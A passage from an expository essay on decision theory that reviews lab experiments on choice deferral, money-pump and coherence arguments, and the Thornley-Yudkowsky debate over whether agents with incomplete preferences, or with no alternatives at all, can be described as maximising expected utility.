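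One subject behaved much as Schelling did in the bookshop. This subject chose headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and z from a menu of z, w and y, but deferred when the menu contained only v and z, and again when it contained all four. Finding the headsets undesirable can't explain this, because the subject chose both v and z from other menus. The number of options can't explain it either, because the subject chose from menus of three but deferred at a menu of two.

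In the first experiment, subjects could try the headsets before their final pick, so some may have deferred to learn more, as Dev did. In the second experiment, subjects could learn nothing by waiting, but they deferred about as often. The size of the menu made almost no difference to how often people deferred, which counts against overload as the explanation.

### Gift cards

Subjects in the headset experiments could pick only one headset at a time, so they couldn't show indifference between two. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, let people choose as many options as they liked. He recruited 282 subjects and showed them 50 menus of two, three or four options, taken from six bundles of gift cards worth £20 each. He later drew one menu for each subject, and a subject who had chosen everything on it received one of its bundles at random. Half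 of the subjects could also defer, which cost them 30p if he drew that menu.

Gerasimou analysed 273 of the subjects, 135 of whom were free to defer. Of those 135, 69 (51%) deferred at least once, typically at only a few menus. Among the subjects who were free to defer, 13% were perfectly consistent in the choices they made, compared with 4% of those who were forced to choose. These figures are much lower than those for headsets, but the subjects faced almost twice as many menus and could choose several bundles at once, which gave them more ways to contradict themselves. Of the 17 perfectly consistent subjects who were free to defer, 14 had deferred at least once.

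Gerasimou compared the indecisiveness model with two rivals that do not allow deferral. One was utility maximisation with ties, and in the other, a person whose preferences have gaps takes every option that nothing else on the menu beats. He counted a subject as fitting a model if changing at most 10 of the subject's 50 decisions would make them all match it. Among the unforced subjects, 28% fitted the indecisiveness model best, 24% fitted utility maximisation best, 5% fitted the other model with gaps best, and 42% fitted none of the three. Only seven subjects fitted the indecisiveness model perfectly, and only three fitted utility maximisation perfectly.

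Subjects deferred at 12% of the menus with two options, 7% of those with three and 4% of those with four. If having more options made people defer, the rate should have risen. But "I'm not choosing now" was always at the bottom of the list, and subjects often had to scroll down to reach it, so longer menus may have made deferring a little harder. The subjects who deferred seem to have read the menus first, since they took about 6 seconds to defer when there were two options and about 13 seconds when there were four.

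### Lotteries shown five times

If people defer because they haven't yet made up their minds, they should defer less when they see the same menu again. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed each of 15 menus five times to 308 subjects in Britain and Germany. Each menu had two to four lotteries with money prizes. Subjects could always defer, at a cost of 50 pence or cents if the experimenters drew that menu for payment. They learned nothing new between rounds.

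In each of the five rounds, 15 or 16% of the subjects deferred at least once. Subjects' choices became more consistent over the rounds, and the share whose choices fitted a strict ranking rose from 39% in the first round to 68.5% in the last. Over all 75 decisions, 26% of subjects made choices that fitted a single complete ranking, if subjects are counted as indifferent between lotteries when they picked different ones from the same menu at different times. Dohmen and Gerasimou didn't test the three models of deferral against one another, and they had no comparison group that was forced to choose.

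The steady rate of deferral may reflect what the economist Amartya Sen called assertive incompleteness, a gap in preferences that more thought or information would not close. But a person could also defer in every round because they find certain sums tedious. The results for particular menus give some support to the second explanation.

Of the 486 deferrals in the experiment, 192 were at a single pair of lotteries, and 20 subjects deferred at that pair all five times. Both lotteries gave a 62.5% chance of nothing. One added a 15% chance of 10 and a 22.5% chance of 20, in pounds or euros, and the other added a 20% chance of 9 and a 17.5% chance of 24. Each is equivalent to a 50% chance of playing one lottery from a simpler pair that was also in the experiment. Under the independence axiom, anyone who has a gap between the complicated lotteries also has one between the simpler ones, so someone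 who defers only because of a gap should defer at both pairs. Subjects deferred at the simpler pair only 59 times. The awkward percentages, or the lower stakes, must have led many of them to defer at the complicated pair.

Yet the overload model fails here too. One menu of four contained the complicated pair and two better lotteries, one of which was clearly or almost clearly the best of the four. In the overload model, adding options never makes a menu less complex, so anyone who found the pair too complex should also have deferred at the menu of four. Subjects deferred at the menu of four only 13 times. Perhaps they disliked comparing the two lotteries in the pair, and no longer had to once there was an obvious winner.

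Some people would rather leave a hard choice to chance than put it off. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl. Subjects could choose a lottery with known probabilities, choose a bet with unknown ones, or let a randomising device decide. Half of the subjects used the device more than once. Of these, about half would never pay to use it, as expected if they had a gap in their preferences. About a third always would, which suggests that they liked randomising for its own sake.

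### What the fee shows

Someone who cares about money and is indifferent between two headsets should pick either one rather than pay to defer, so a fee helps to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. But subjects paid the fee only if the experimenters drew that menu, and in the headset experiments only if they were also among the quarter who won. The expected cost of each deferral was therefore less than a penny in all three studies. A subject who was indifferent, or had a definite but slight preference, could still think it worth a fraction of a penny to avoid working out which option to take.

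Deferring also didn't let anyone refuse for good. If the experimenters drew a menu at which a subject had deferred, she still had to pick something from it, and she paid the fee as well. So even if she disliked everything on a menu, that gave her little reason to defer. Dohmen and Gerasimou make a similar point about their lotteries, which all offered a chance of money.

These experiments concern people who have preferences and can act on them. Most of the subjects who deferred at some menus chose from others, and the models fit their deferrals to a ranking that the researchers inferred largely from those choices. Even to defer, subjects had to act by clicking "I'm not choosing now".

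### A person who defers at every menu

Five subjects in the gift-card study deferred at all 50 menus. Gerasimou left them out of the analysis, along with four who always chose everything, because he considered their behaviour "completely uninformative".

All three models of deferral fit a record in which the person always defers. According to the undesirability model, no bundle of gift cards beats the person's benchmark. According to the indecisiveness model, she can't compare any two bundles. According to the overload model, even two bundles are too many. There are 4,683 complete rankings of six bundles, counting those with ties. The undesirability and overload models are compatible with all of them, including the one that ties all six bundles, because the person never gets as far as using her ranking. The indecisiveness model is compatible with none of them, because it requires that she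 can't compare any pair. So a person who always defers may have a detailed ranking, be indifferent between all the bundles, or have no ranking of them at all.

A few choices wouldn't necessarily help. One subject in the gift-card study deferred at 42 of the 50 menus, and changing seven of her decisions would have made her record fit the indecisiveness model perfectly. But when Gerasimou simulated people who deferred at the same 42 menus and chose at random from the other eight, her fit was no better than expected by chance.

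The gift-card study had no single-option menus, though they would have helped. The first headset experiment did, and at least one participant must have accepted each of the five headsets when it was offered alone and deferred at all 26 larger menus. We can infer this because the participant whose choices fit utility maximisation worst was 26 decisions away from it, which is possible only if that person deferred at every larger menu, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues had already removed everyone who deferred at a single headset. These choices rule out undesirability but not the other two models. Offering a choice between a headset and the same headset with £5 could separate those two. Someone who merely can't compare different headsets would take the one with the money, while someone for whom two options are always too many would still defer.

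If a person also refuses options offered singly, only the undesirability model fits, but she may have a reason that none of the models covers. In the first headset experiment, 58 subjects deferred at least once when offered a single headset, although waiting could only cost them money and would leave them with the same headset to pick. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these subjects because it was unclear what their other deferrals meant. Even if the undesirability model is right about a person, it doesn't show how she ranks the options she refuses. Gerasimou notes that an observer can't know whether she is able to rank them at all.

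## What do coherence theorems say about an agent with no alternatives?

According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to do worse by its own standards than it could have done. An agent with only one option can never do worse than it could have done, so in a sense it maximises expected utility, whatever utility function we assign to it.

### Three trades, thirty trades and none

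Suppose Faye prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple). Faye will pay one cent for any swap that gets her a fruit she prefers.

An agent starts with an apple. She pays a trader one cent to swap it for a cherry, another cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She loses 3 cents each time she completes this cycle, so she has lost 30 cents after ten cycles. If she never trades, she keeps her apple and all her money.

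*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a less obvious example. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. In the first trade she treats an orange as worth at least 4 apples, and in the second as worth at most 2. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade.

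If nobody offers Faye a trade, or if she can't accept one, she loses nothing by her preferences and has no practical reason to change them. They may still be irrational. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), holds that if preferences would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He thinks being rational shouldn't depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how likely Faye is to be offered such a trade.

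Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks the more practical question of whether highly capable AI systems would avoid such losses. He argues that being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefit. Faye's preferences would probably be a serious danger to her only if other people knew about them, wanted to exploit them and could do so. She could also lose money without an exploiter if events happened to present her with the wrong series of choices.

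Bales points out that a company board can have cyclic preferences if it decides by majority vote. Suppose the first member ranks apples first, then bananas, then cherries. The second ranks bananas first, then cherries, then apples, and the third ranks cherries first, then apples, then bananas. Each member is consistent, but the majority has Faye's preferences. Many companies vote this way and survive, perhaps because nobody exploits them or because voting has other benefits.

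Gustafsson's principle covers only possible situations. If somebody ties Faye to a chair, she could still have been free to trade, so on his view her preferences are irrational even then. The principle is harder to apply to an agent that could never have had a second option, because a series of trades may not be a possible situation for it.

### Refusing every offer

The trader's first scheme works only if Faye doesn't think ahead. Suppose she knows she will get three offers: a cherry for her apple, a banana for the cherry, and an apple for the banana and a cent. She would accept the last offer if she had a banana, so accepting the second would leave her with an apple and a cent less. She would rather have the cherry, so she stops after the first trade and loses nothing.

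Gustafsson describes a scheme that also works on people who think ahead. The trader first offers to go away for one cent. If Faye refuses, he offers her a banana for her apple, and if she refuses that, a cherry for her apple. She reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At the last offer she would take the cherry.
2. At the second offer she therefore has a choice between a banana and a cherry, and she would take the banana.
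3. At the first offer she therefore has a choice between her apple less a cent and a banana. She prefers the apple even with a cent less, so she pays.

She could have kept both the apple and the cent by refusing all three offers.

An agent is exploited, in Gustafsson's sense, if it pays for something it could have kept for free by declining every offer. An agent that always declines never pays, so no money pump works on it, whatever its preferences.

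An agent that never acts may still miss out on things it wants. Suppose Gus prefers cherries to apples. Somebody offers him a cherry for his apple, free of charge, and he declines. He hasn't paid anything, but he would have got something he prefers by accepting, so his policy is dominated.

An agent can also miss out even if it never refuses anything it prefers to what it has. Suppose Carla has an apple, and has a preferential gap between apples and bananas. She can swap the apple for a banana, and then the banana for an apple and a cent. If she refuses the first swap because she doesn't prefer the banana, she keeps the apple but misses out on the cent.

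Gustafsson doesn't treat missing out on a benefit as proof of irrational preferences, because missing out is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a trader might offer someone a dollar, then another, and so on without end. She can stop at any time and keep the money, but if she never stops, she must return it all and pay a penalty. If she stops at 100 dollars, she could have had 101. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should refuse even the first dollar, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary. Gus, however, could have avoided missing out, because he got only one offer.

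An agent with only one option can't choose whether to accept or refuse an offer. Its only policy is undominated because no other policy is available. Two theorems connect undominated or optimal policies with probabilities and utilities.

### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first version of the complete class theorem in the 1940s. It concerns a decision maker who doesn't know what state the world is in. She may observe some evidence, and she follows a rule that tells her what to do in response. Each rule has an expected loss in each state. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule is one that minimises

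π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₖLₖ

for some probabilities π₁ to πₖ of the states, where L₁ to Lₖ are the rule's expected losses in those states.

*On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem in its simplest form: a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some assignment of probabilities. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the exact version. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, and the probabilities may be zero for some states. Conversely, if there are finitely many states and each has a positive probability, a Bayes rule with finite expected loss is admissible. Without these conditions, it may not be. For example, suppose two rules both lose 1 if it stays dry, but one loses 5 if it rains and the other loses 2. Someone certain that it will stay dry minimises her expected loss with either rule, though the first is dominated.

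*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains that the idea of the proof is geometric. Suppose Dev must decide today whether to keep a banana worth 6 or swap it for an apple worth 10 if it is crisp and 4 if it is mealy. His loss is how far he falls short of the better fruit. If he keeps the banana, he loses 4 if the apple is crisp and 0 if it is mealy. If he swaps, he loses 0 if it is crisp and 2 if it is mealy. If he throws the banana away and takes nothing, he loses 10 or 6.

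We can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its two losses. Keeping the banana is the point (4, 0). Another rule would dominate it if at least one of that rule's losses were smaller and neither were larger. No available rule does, even if Dev can decide by tossing a coin. We can therefore draw a straight line through (4, 0) with all the available points on or above it, and the slope of this line gives the probabilities. If the apple is crisp with probability p, Dev's expected loss is 4p if he keeps the banana and 2(1 − p) if he swaps it, so keeping it is best if p is at most 1/3. Throwing it away is never best.

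Now suppose Dev can only keep the banana. The plot then has only one point, (4, 0), and a line through it can have any slope. Keeping the banana therefore minimises his expected loss for every p from 0 to 1. Different losses would move the point, but it would still be the only one. So an agent with one option follows a Bayes rule whatever probabilities and losses we assign.

The theorem shows that an undominated agent acts as if it had probabilities, but only by assuming that each outcome already has a numerical loss.

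### The toy coherence theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, starts with an agent's behaviour and examines which values would make that behaviour optimal. At each step, the agent's current state and action determine its next state. Only the final state has a value, so the path to it doesn't matter.

Suppose a policy sometimes ends in state X when it could have reached Y, and sometimes in Y when it could have reached X. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if such equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a constant utility function, and that otherwise it is also optimal for some non-constant one.

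Their example is an agent that always stays in the same state, though it could reach any other state at every step. Suppose the states are having an apple, having a banana and having a cherry. An agent that starts with the apple keeps it when it could have had either of the others, so u(apple) must be at least as high as u(banana) and u(cherry). The same reasoning applies to an agent that starts with the banana or the cherry, so all three utilities must be equal.

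If fewer swaps are possible, staying put tells us less about the agent's utilities:

| Swaps the agent could make | Utility functions for which staying put is optimal |
|---|---|
| Any fruit for any other | Only constant ones |
| An apple for a banana, and back | Any with u(apple) = u(banana) |
| An apple for a banana, but not back | Any with u(apple) ≥ u(banana) |
| None | All |

The choices of an agent that always declines can therefore imply a constant utility function, while the behavior of an agent with only one option is consistent with any utility function, even though both agents leave the fruit where it is.

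The first row depends on what the agent would do from every starting point. If an agent starts with an apple and keeps it forever, its actual behaviour shows only that u(apple) is at least as high as the other two numbers. Wentworth and Lorell say coherence is about revealed preferences, but a policy in their theorem also specifies what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.

The theorem also applies to agents that are only approximately optimal. Suppose Ben would make any swap that gained him more than two cents' worth of utility, but doesn't think smaller gains are worth the effort. If he always keeps the fruit he has when he could swap it for any other, the fruits' values can differ by at most two cents.

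Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. The proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem also requires that only the final state has value. If each step could have its own value, any policy would be optimal for some values that aren't constant, which is why people often object that any behaviour maximises something. One commenter complained that a coherence theorem should start from preferences and prove that a utility function exists, whereas this one assumes that outcomes have values.

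### Existence and uniqueness

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy its axioms has a utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. When an agent has only one option, however, every utility function fits its behaviour. One function might give an apple 1 and a banana 0, another might reverse these numbers, and a third might give both 0. The agent's only option maximises all three. The agent therefore behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but we can't use this to work out what it wants.

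Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as possible with a limited budget. Robert pays for every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life and for none that costs more than $600,000. No available treatment falls in between, so his decisions fit a price of $510,000 per life just as well as one of $590,000. The range would be wider if he made fewer decisions. If his only decisions were to accept a treatment at $100,000 per life and reject one at $2 million, any price in between would fit, and if he had no decisions to make, any price would fit.

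*Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies representation theorems to language models. It proposes penalties for incoherent answers. Each penalty is zero if and only if the answers meet a particular standard of rationality, such as fitting some utility function. The paper notes that coherence doesn't restrict which objective fits the answers. A model that had never ranked anything would have no penalty for incoherent preferences, because it would have no rankings that could contradict each other.

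An agent can also have many utility functions because it has gaps in its preferences. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) drops the completeness axiom and represents an agent's preferences by a family of utility functions, in general an infinite one. In representations of this kind, the agent considers one option at least as good as another only if every function ranks it at least as high. Carla's family would include a function that ranks the apple higher and one that ranks the banana higher. Neither describes her by itself, because each includes a preference she doesn't have. By contrast, the utility functions that fit the behaviour of an agent with one option are competing descriptions, and any of them might be right.

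### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that coherence arguments need a theorem showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated policies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility, and that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated policies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does mention dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do apply to preferences, but they need further assumptions, which people can reject.

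An agent with one option is a simple example in Thornley's favour. When Faye is tied to her chair, she has no dominated policy, but if her preferences are still cyclic, no utility function fits them. Every utility function fits her behaviour, so it is a weak reply to say that coherence is about behaviour and that some utility function fits hers.

Thornley's example is an agent that can act. Suppose Carla has an apple. She has no preference between it and a banana, and still has none if the apple comes with a cent less. A trader offers her the banana for the apple. If she accepts, he offers her back the apple for the banana and a cent. Her preferences allow her to accept both offers, which would leave her with the apple and a cent less, but they don't require her to accept the second. Thornley suggests a rule against choosing any option worse than one already turned down. Carla gave up the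 apple in the first trade, so under this rule she refuses the apple with a cent less and keeps the banana.

Thornley argues that this rule protects agents from every money pump for completeness and never makes them act against their preferences. He assumes that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know which trades are coming, and that they can predict their own later choices. He later added a second rule, that an agent shouldn't settle for an option if it could go on to get something better. This rule would have got Carla the apple and a cent from the earlier trader, who offered her a banana first.

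Gustafsson had already considered and rejected a similar approach, in which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He also describes a series of four offers that he thinks would force Carla to pay. She has an apple, and each offer comes only if she refuses the one before:

1. The trader goes away for one cent.
2. The trader goes away for two cents.
3. She can swap the apple for a banana.
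4. She can swap the apple for a banana with a cent less.

At the fourth offer, she has a gap, so she might choose either option. At the third, taking the banana is safer, since refusing might leave her with the banana and a cent less, and can't get her anything she prefers to the banana. At the second, she has a gap between the banana and the apple with two cents less, so she might pay the two cents. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her two cents, and can't get her anything she prefers to her apple with one cent less. So she pays one cent, though she could have kept the apple without paying.

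Carla can avoid paying if she follows Thornley's rules, because after refusing the banana, she would not accept the banana with a cent less. Gustafsson objects that the banana is no longer available at the fourth offer, so her earlier refusal shouldn't matter. But his objection is about what it is rational for Carla to do, while Thornley is asking what capable artificial agents will do. An agent might follow Thornley's rule because doing so avoids losses, even if breaking the rule at the last offer would be equally rational.

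Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that money pumps can supply the assumptions the complete class theorem needs. If an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump, and the agent won't object. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule will sometimes refuse such swaps. He added that the theorem's proof fails for an agent with incomplete preferences because we can't assign each outcome a single number. Without those numbers, we can't plot a point, draw a line through it, or read probabilities off the line.

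Yudkowsky wanted an example of a powerful agent whose actual behaviour is incoherent but undominated. Without one, he thought, Thornley's argument was no better than pointing to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Another critic said that Thornley had replaced one assumption about preferences with several about foresight and sticking to a policy. Thornley agreed, but said that agents with many gaps in their preferences may behave quite differently from agents that maximise expected utility.

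In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance, or change themselves, in ways that complete their preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems meant to show that such agents can avoid dominated policies without completing their preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades are coming. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble. For example, if Carla thinks there is an even chance that someone will later offer her an apple and a cent for a banana, she can consider that when deciding whether to accept the banana.

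Researchers still disagree about completeness. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, argues that completeness is neither a convincing requirement of rationality nor psychologically plausible. Even for agents with complete preferences, money pumps don't establish every axiom. As Bales notes, nobody has found one for continuity. Gustafsson's closest substitute involves an agent that will pay a fixed sum to avoid a bad outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. This agent may be making a bad bargain, but it does avoid the risk it pays to avoid.

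Other money pumps target agents that treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that all such agents are vulnerable under very general conditions. But a money pump works only if the agent can make at least one trade, so it can't exploit an agent with one option.

### Which agents are under pressure to be coherent?

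People who use coherence arguments to predict what agents will be like often assume that incoherent agents will change to avoid losses. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that the pressure to change affects only agents with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Even then, an agent is likely to change only if it can detect the problem, has a large enough chance of losing something, wants to become coherent because of that chance, and can alter its preferences.

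Faye is under no such pressure while she is tied to her chair. She may notice that her preferences are cyclic, but she can't make a choice that loses her money. If she expects someone to untie her tomorrow, she has a reason to remove the cycle today. Removing it would be something she could do, so in that case she has more than one option.

An agent that always declines can thwart its own preferences, as Gus does when he refuses the cherry. But a money pump can't exploit him. His ranking of fruit is already consistent, so he needs to start accepting offers rather than become more coherent.

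Whether Faye has a utility function while she is tied up depends on what preferences are. On the choice-based account, if she has been tied up all her life, she has never made a choice that could reveal a cycle, so any utility function fits her. On the dispositional account, her preferences are cyclic if, once untied, she would pay for a series of trades that left her with the fruit she started with, and then no utility function fits them. An agent with one option might have no dispositions to choose between fruits, in which case the theorems would have no preferences to apply to.

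On the mental-state account, Faye's preferences can be cyclic even if she would never make a trade. Gustafsson himself holds a similar view, on which a preference is a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one compares them. He likens this to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work each one out when needed. Someone who could never take any fruit might still be able to compare an apple with a banana. Her rankings might fit a utility function, have gaps or form a cycle, and in each case her only policy would be undominated.

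## Is a rock indifferent, or does it have no preferences?

A rock has no cyclic preferences for a trader to exploit, but it could be described either as ranking all outcomes equally or as not ranking them at all. Yudkowsky and Thornley disagreed about which description is right while arguing about coherence theorems.

Yudkowsky compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, and suspected that Thornley's agents were partway between agents and rocks. They lacked preferences about various things, and Thornley refused to say that they were following dominated policies.

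Thornley replied that Yudkowsky was "pushing towards the wrong limit". He said that one can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. The agents he had in mind prefer some options to others, and their preferences have gaps only between some pairs of options.

Another participant thought both descriptions fit and compared the rock to a Rorschach test. The rock is undominated under either description, but it is incoherent if viewed as having no preferences and coherent if viewed as having a constant utility function.

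### Two rankings without a preference

A ≽ B means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B. Under total indifference, this is true for every pair of options, while under an empty ranking it is true only when A and B are the same option. For example, an apple, a banana and a cherry form nine ordered pairs, counting each fruit paired with itself. Total indifference includes all nine, and an empty ranking includes only the three that pair a fruit with itself.

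An agent strictly prefers one of two different options only if ≽ holds between them in one direction and not the other. Under total indifference it holds in both directions, and under an empty ranking it holds in neither, so neither ranking contains a strict preference.

Only one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms distinguishes the two rankings:

| Axiom | Total indifference | Empty ranking |
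|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds, because A ≽ B for every pair | Fails if there are at least two options |
| Transitivity | Holds, because A ≽ C whatever A and C are | Holds, because A ≽ B and B ≽ C only if all three are the same option |
| Continuity | Holds, because no option lies strictly between two others | Holds for the same reason |
| Independence | Holds, because A and B tie, and so do their mixtures with C | Holds, because if A and B are different, so are their mixtures with C, and the agent ranks neither pair |

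A totally indifferent agent therefore has a utility function, and it must be constant. If every outcome has a utility of 5, every gamble has an expected utility of 5, so all gambles tie. Any other number would work as well as 5. The method that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4 doesn't work here, because the top of its scale must be an outcome that the agent prefers to another.

An agent with an empty ranking has no utility function, because its preferences are incomplete. One can still represent it, like Carla, by a family of utility functions, with A ≽ B only if every function in the family ranks A at least as high as B. The family of all utility functions leaves any two different gambles unranked. If two gambles differ, some outcome is likelier under the first and another is likelier under the second, so a function that values only one of these outcomes and a function that values only the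 other rank the gambles in opposite orders. By contrast, a family containing only a constant function represents total indifference.

### Does a rock have preferential gaps?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley, writing as EJT, defines a preferential gap between A and B as a case where neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A. He tests for a gap by making one option slightly better or worse. In his example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg.

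In his reply to Yudkowsky, Thornley used the test as a definition. An agent has a gap between A and B, he wrote, if and only if it has no strict preference between them and some improvement or worsening of one of them fails to create a strict preference. By this definition, a rock has no gaps:

1. Suppose a rock has a gap between A and B.
2. Then there is a better or worse version of one of them, such as an A+ that the rock strictly prefers to A.
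3. But a rock doesn't strictly prefer anything to anything.

Thornley also held that an agent's preferences are incomplete if and only if it has a gap, so on this view the rock's preferences are complete. Under the formal definition, however, there is a gap between two options whenever ≽ holds in neither direction. An agent with an empty ranking therefore has a gap between every two options, which makes its preferences as incomplete as possible.

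The definitions give different answers because a gap can exist without any improvement that would expose it. Suppose an observer adds a dollar to the egg, and the rock still doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. This doesn't show that the rock has a gap, because a dollar is an improvement only for an agent that likes dollars. The observer would get the same result from an agent that ranked all outcomes as exactly equal, because that agent would also rank the egg with the dollar equal to the egg without it.

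The test works better on people who want something. Suppose Iris has compared apples with bananas and judges them exactly equal, while Noel has never formed a view about either. Both like money. Iris prefers an apple and a cent to a banana, but Noel may still have no preference. Their responses to the extra cent can therefore be evidence of whether each is indifferent between the fruits or has no ranking of them. If neither wanted anything, an observer would have to find out some other way whether Iris had made a judgement of equality that Noel had not.

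Thornley's remark about the wrong limit doesn't depend on how one defines a gap. Suppose one tries to give an agent a utility function by treating every missing preference as a tie. For a rock, this makes all the numbers equal, and nothing contradicts them. Now take Thornley's example of an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse option A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. Treating the missing preferences as ties gives

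u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A−)

so u(A) = u(A−). But the agent prefers A to A−, so u(A) must be greater than u(A−). No utility function fits this agent, and the obstacle is the one strict preference it has. If it lost that preference, a constant function would fit. An agent with gaps is therefore harder to represent than a rock, and one can't dismiss it by treating it as a thing on the way to becoming a rock.

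We can't learn much about the rock from the complete class theorem on either description. If the rock has an empty ranking, its outcomes have no numerical losses and the theorem doesn't apply. If it is totally indifferent, the theorem applies, but every policy has the same losses, so all the policies lie at one point on the plot and each is a Bayes rule for any probabilities. No policy is dominated, including the policy of giving away everything one owns. Thornley says that a dominated strategy must be worse in some respect that the agent cares about, and a totally indifferent agent doesn't care about any.

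### Why some theorems exclude total indifference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern could allow total indifference because they took probabilities as given. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) describes Savage's goal as deriving probabilities from preferences, and a totally indifferent agent's preferences can't determine them.

Suppose Sally can have a bet that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Elliott shows how one would work out her confidence in rain if she maximises expected utility:

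P(rain) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

If the dollar is worth 1 to her, nothing is worth 0 and the bet is worth 0.7, she thinks that rain is 70 per cent likely. But suppose she doesn't care about money, so that U($1) = U($0) = 5. Then

U(bet) = P(rain) × 5 + (1 − P(rain)) × 5 = 5

whatever the probability of rain. The formula gives 0/0. She could be certain of rain or certain of sunshine, and she would rank the bet equal to a dollar and equal to nothing in either case. Elliott observes that in most decision theories, if an agent has no preferences between the basic objects of its desires, it has no preferences between bets either, whatever it believes.

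To avoid this problem, theorists assume the agent is not totally indifferent. Elliott calls this assumption non-triviality and finds it in some form in the theorems of Savage, Ramsey and Jeffrey.

The fifth postulate of Savage's theorem, P5, requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another. Savage would say that Sally thinks rain is more likely than snow if she would rather win a prize when it rains than the same prize when it snows. Without P5, there may be nothing she would count as a prize.

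Total indifference is also a problem for Savage's definition of a null event, one that the agent considers practically impossible. According to *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics*, an event is null if the agent is indifferent among all acts given that it occurs, because nobody cares what an act would lead to in circumstances that won't arise. But a totally indifferent agent doesn't care what an act leads to in any circumstances, so rain and the absence of rain would both be null for it. Both would then have a probability of zero, although their probabilities must add up to one.

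Savage's first postulate requires a complete ranking, so his theorem also excludes an agent with no preferences. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a rock, whether the rock is indifferent or has no preferences.

Ramsey began with a proposition that the agent believes to degree 1/2 and that is ethically neutral, meaning that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it is true. The fall of a coin might be an example. Suppose Sally ranks "an apple if heads, a banana if tails" equal to "a banana if heads, an apple if tails". If p is her degree of belief in heads, then

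p × u(apple) + (1 − p) × u(banana) = p × u(banana) + (1 − p) × u(apple)

which simplifies to

(2p − 1) × (u(apple) − u(banana)) = 0

If she prefers one fruit to the other, the second bracket isn't zero, so p must be 1/2. If she is indifferent between them, the equation is true for every p. This is why the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* requires a subject who is not indifferent between the two outcomes. The rest of Ramsey's method depends on this step. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that he used such propositions to measure how strongly the agent prefers one prospect to another, then derived the agent's other degrees of belief from those measurements.

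Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions by how much the agent would like them to be true. His version of non-triviality, the G condition, requires a good proposition whose denial is bad. Let G be "it will rain tomorrow", and suppose Sally is a farmer who wants rain. It is certain that G is either true or false, and in Jeffrey's theory the desirability of that certainty is the average of the desirabilities of G and its denial, weighted by their probabilities. If the certainty has desirability 0, G has 1 and its denial has −3, then

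P(G) × 1 + (1 − P(G)) × (−3) = 0

so P(G) = 3/4. If G and its denial both had desirability 0, any probability would fit. Even with the G condition, Jeffrey's axioms don't in general determine a unique set of probabilities.

One strict preference is also not enough for the other theorems. Suppose we know only that Sally prefers a dollar to nothing, and would rather win it if it rains than if it stays dry. She must think rain is more than 50 per cent likely, but 51 and 99 per cent fit her preferences equally well. To get a single probability, Savage needs her to rank an enormous variety of acts, and Elliott reports that critics find this requirement one of the least plausible parts of the theory.

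These assumptions exclude total indifference because the agent's preferences would contain no information about its beliefs. They don't imply that total indifference is irrational. Eriksson and Hájek use this lack of information to argue against defining belief by preference. Their example is a Zen monk who has beliefs but whom they describe both as having "no preferences" and as "indifferent among all things". Their argument works on either description, but the two describe different rankings.

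### Indifference does not imply inaction

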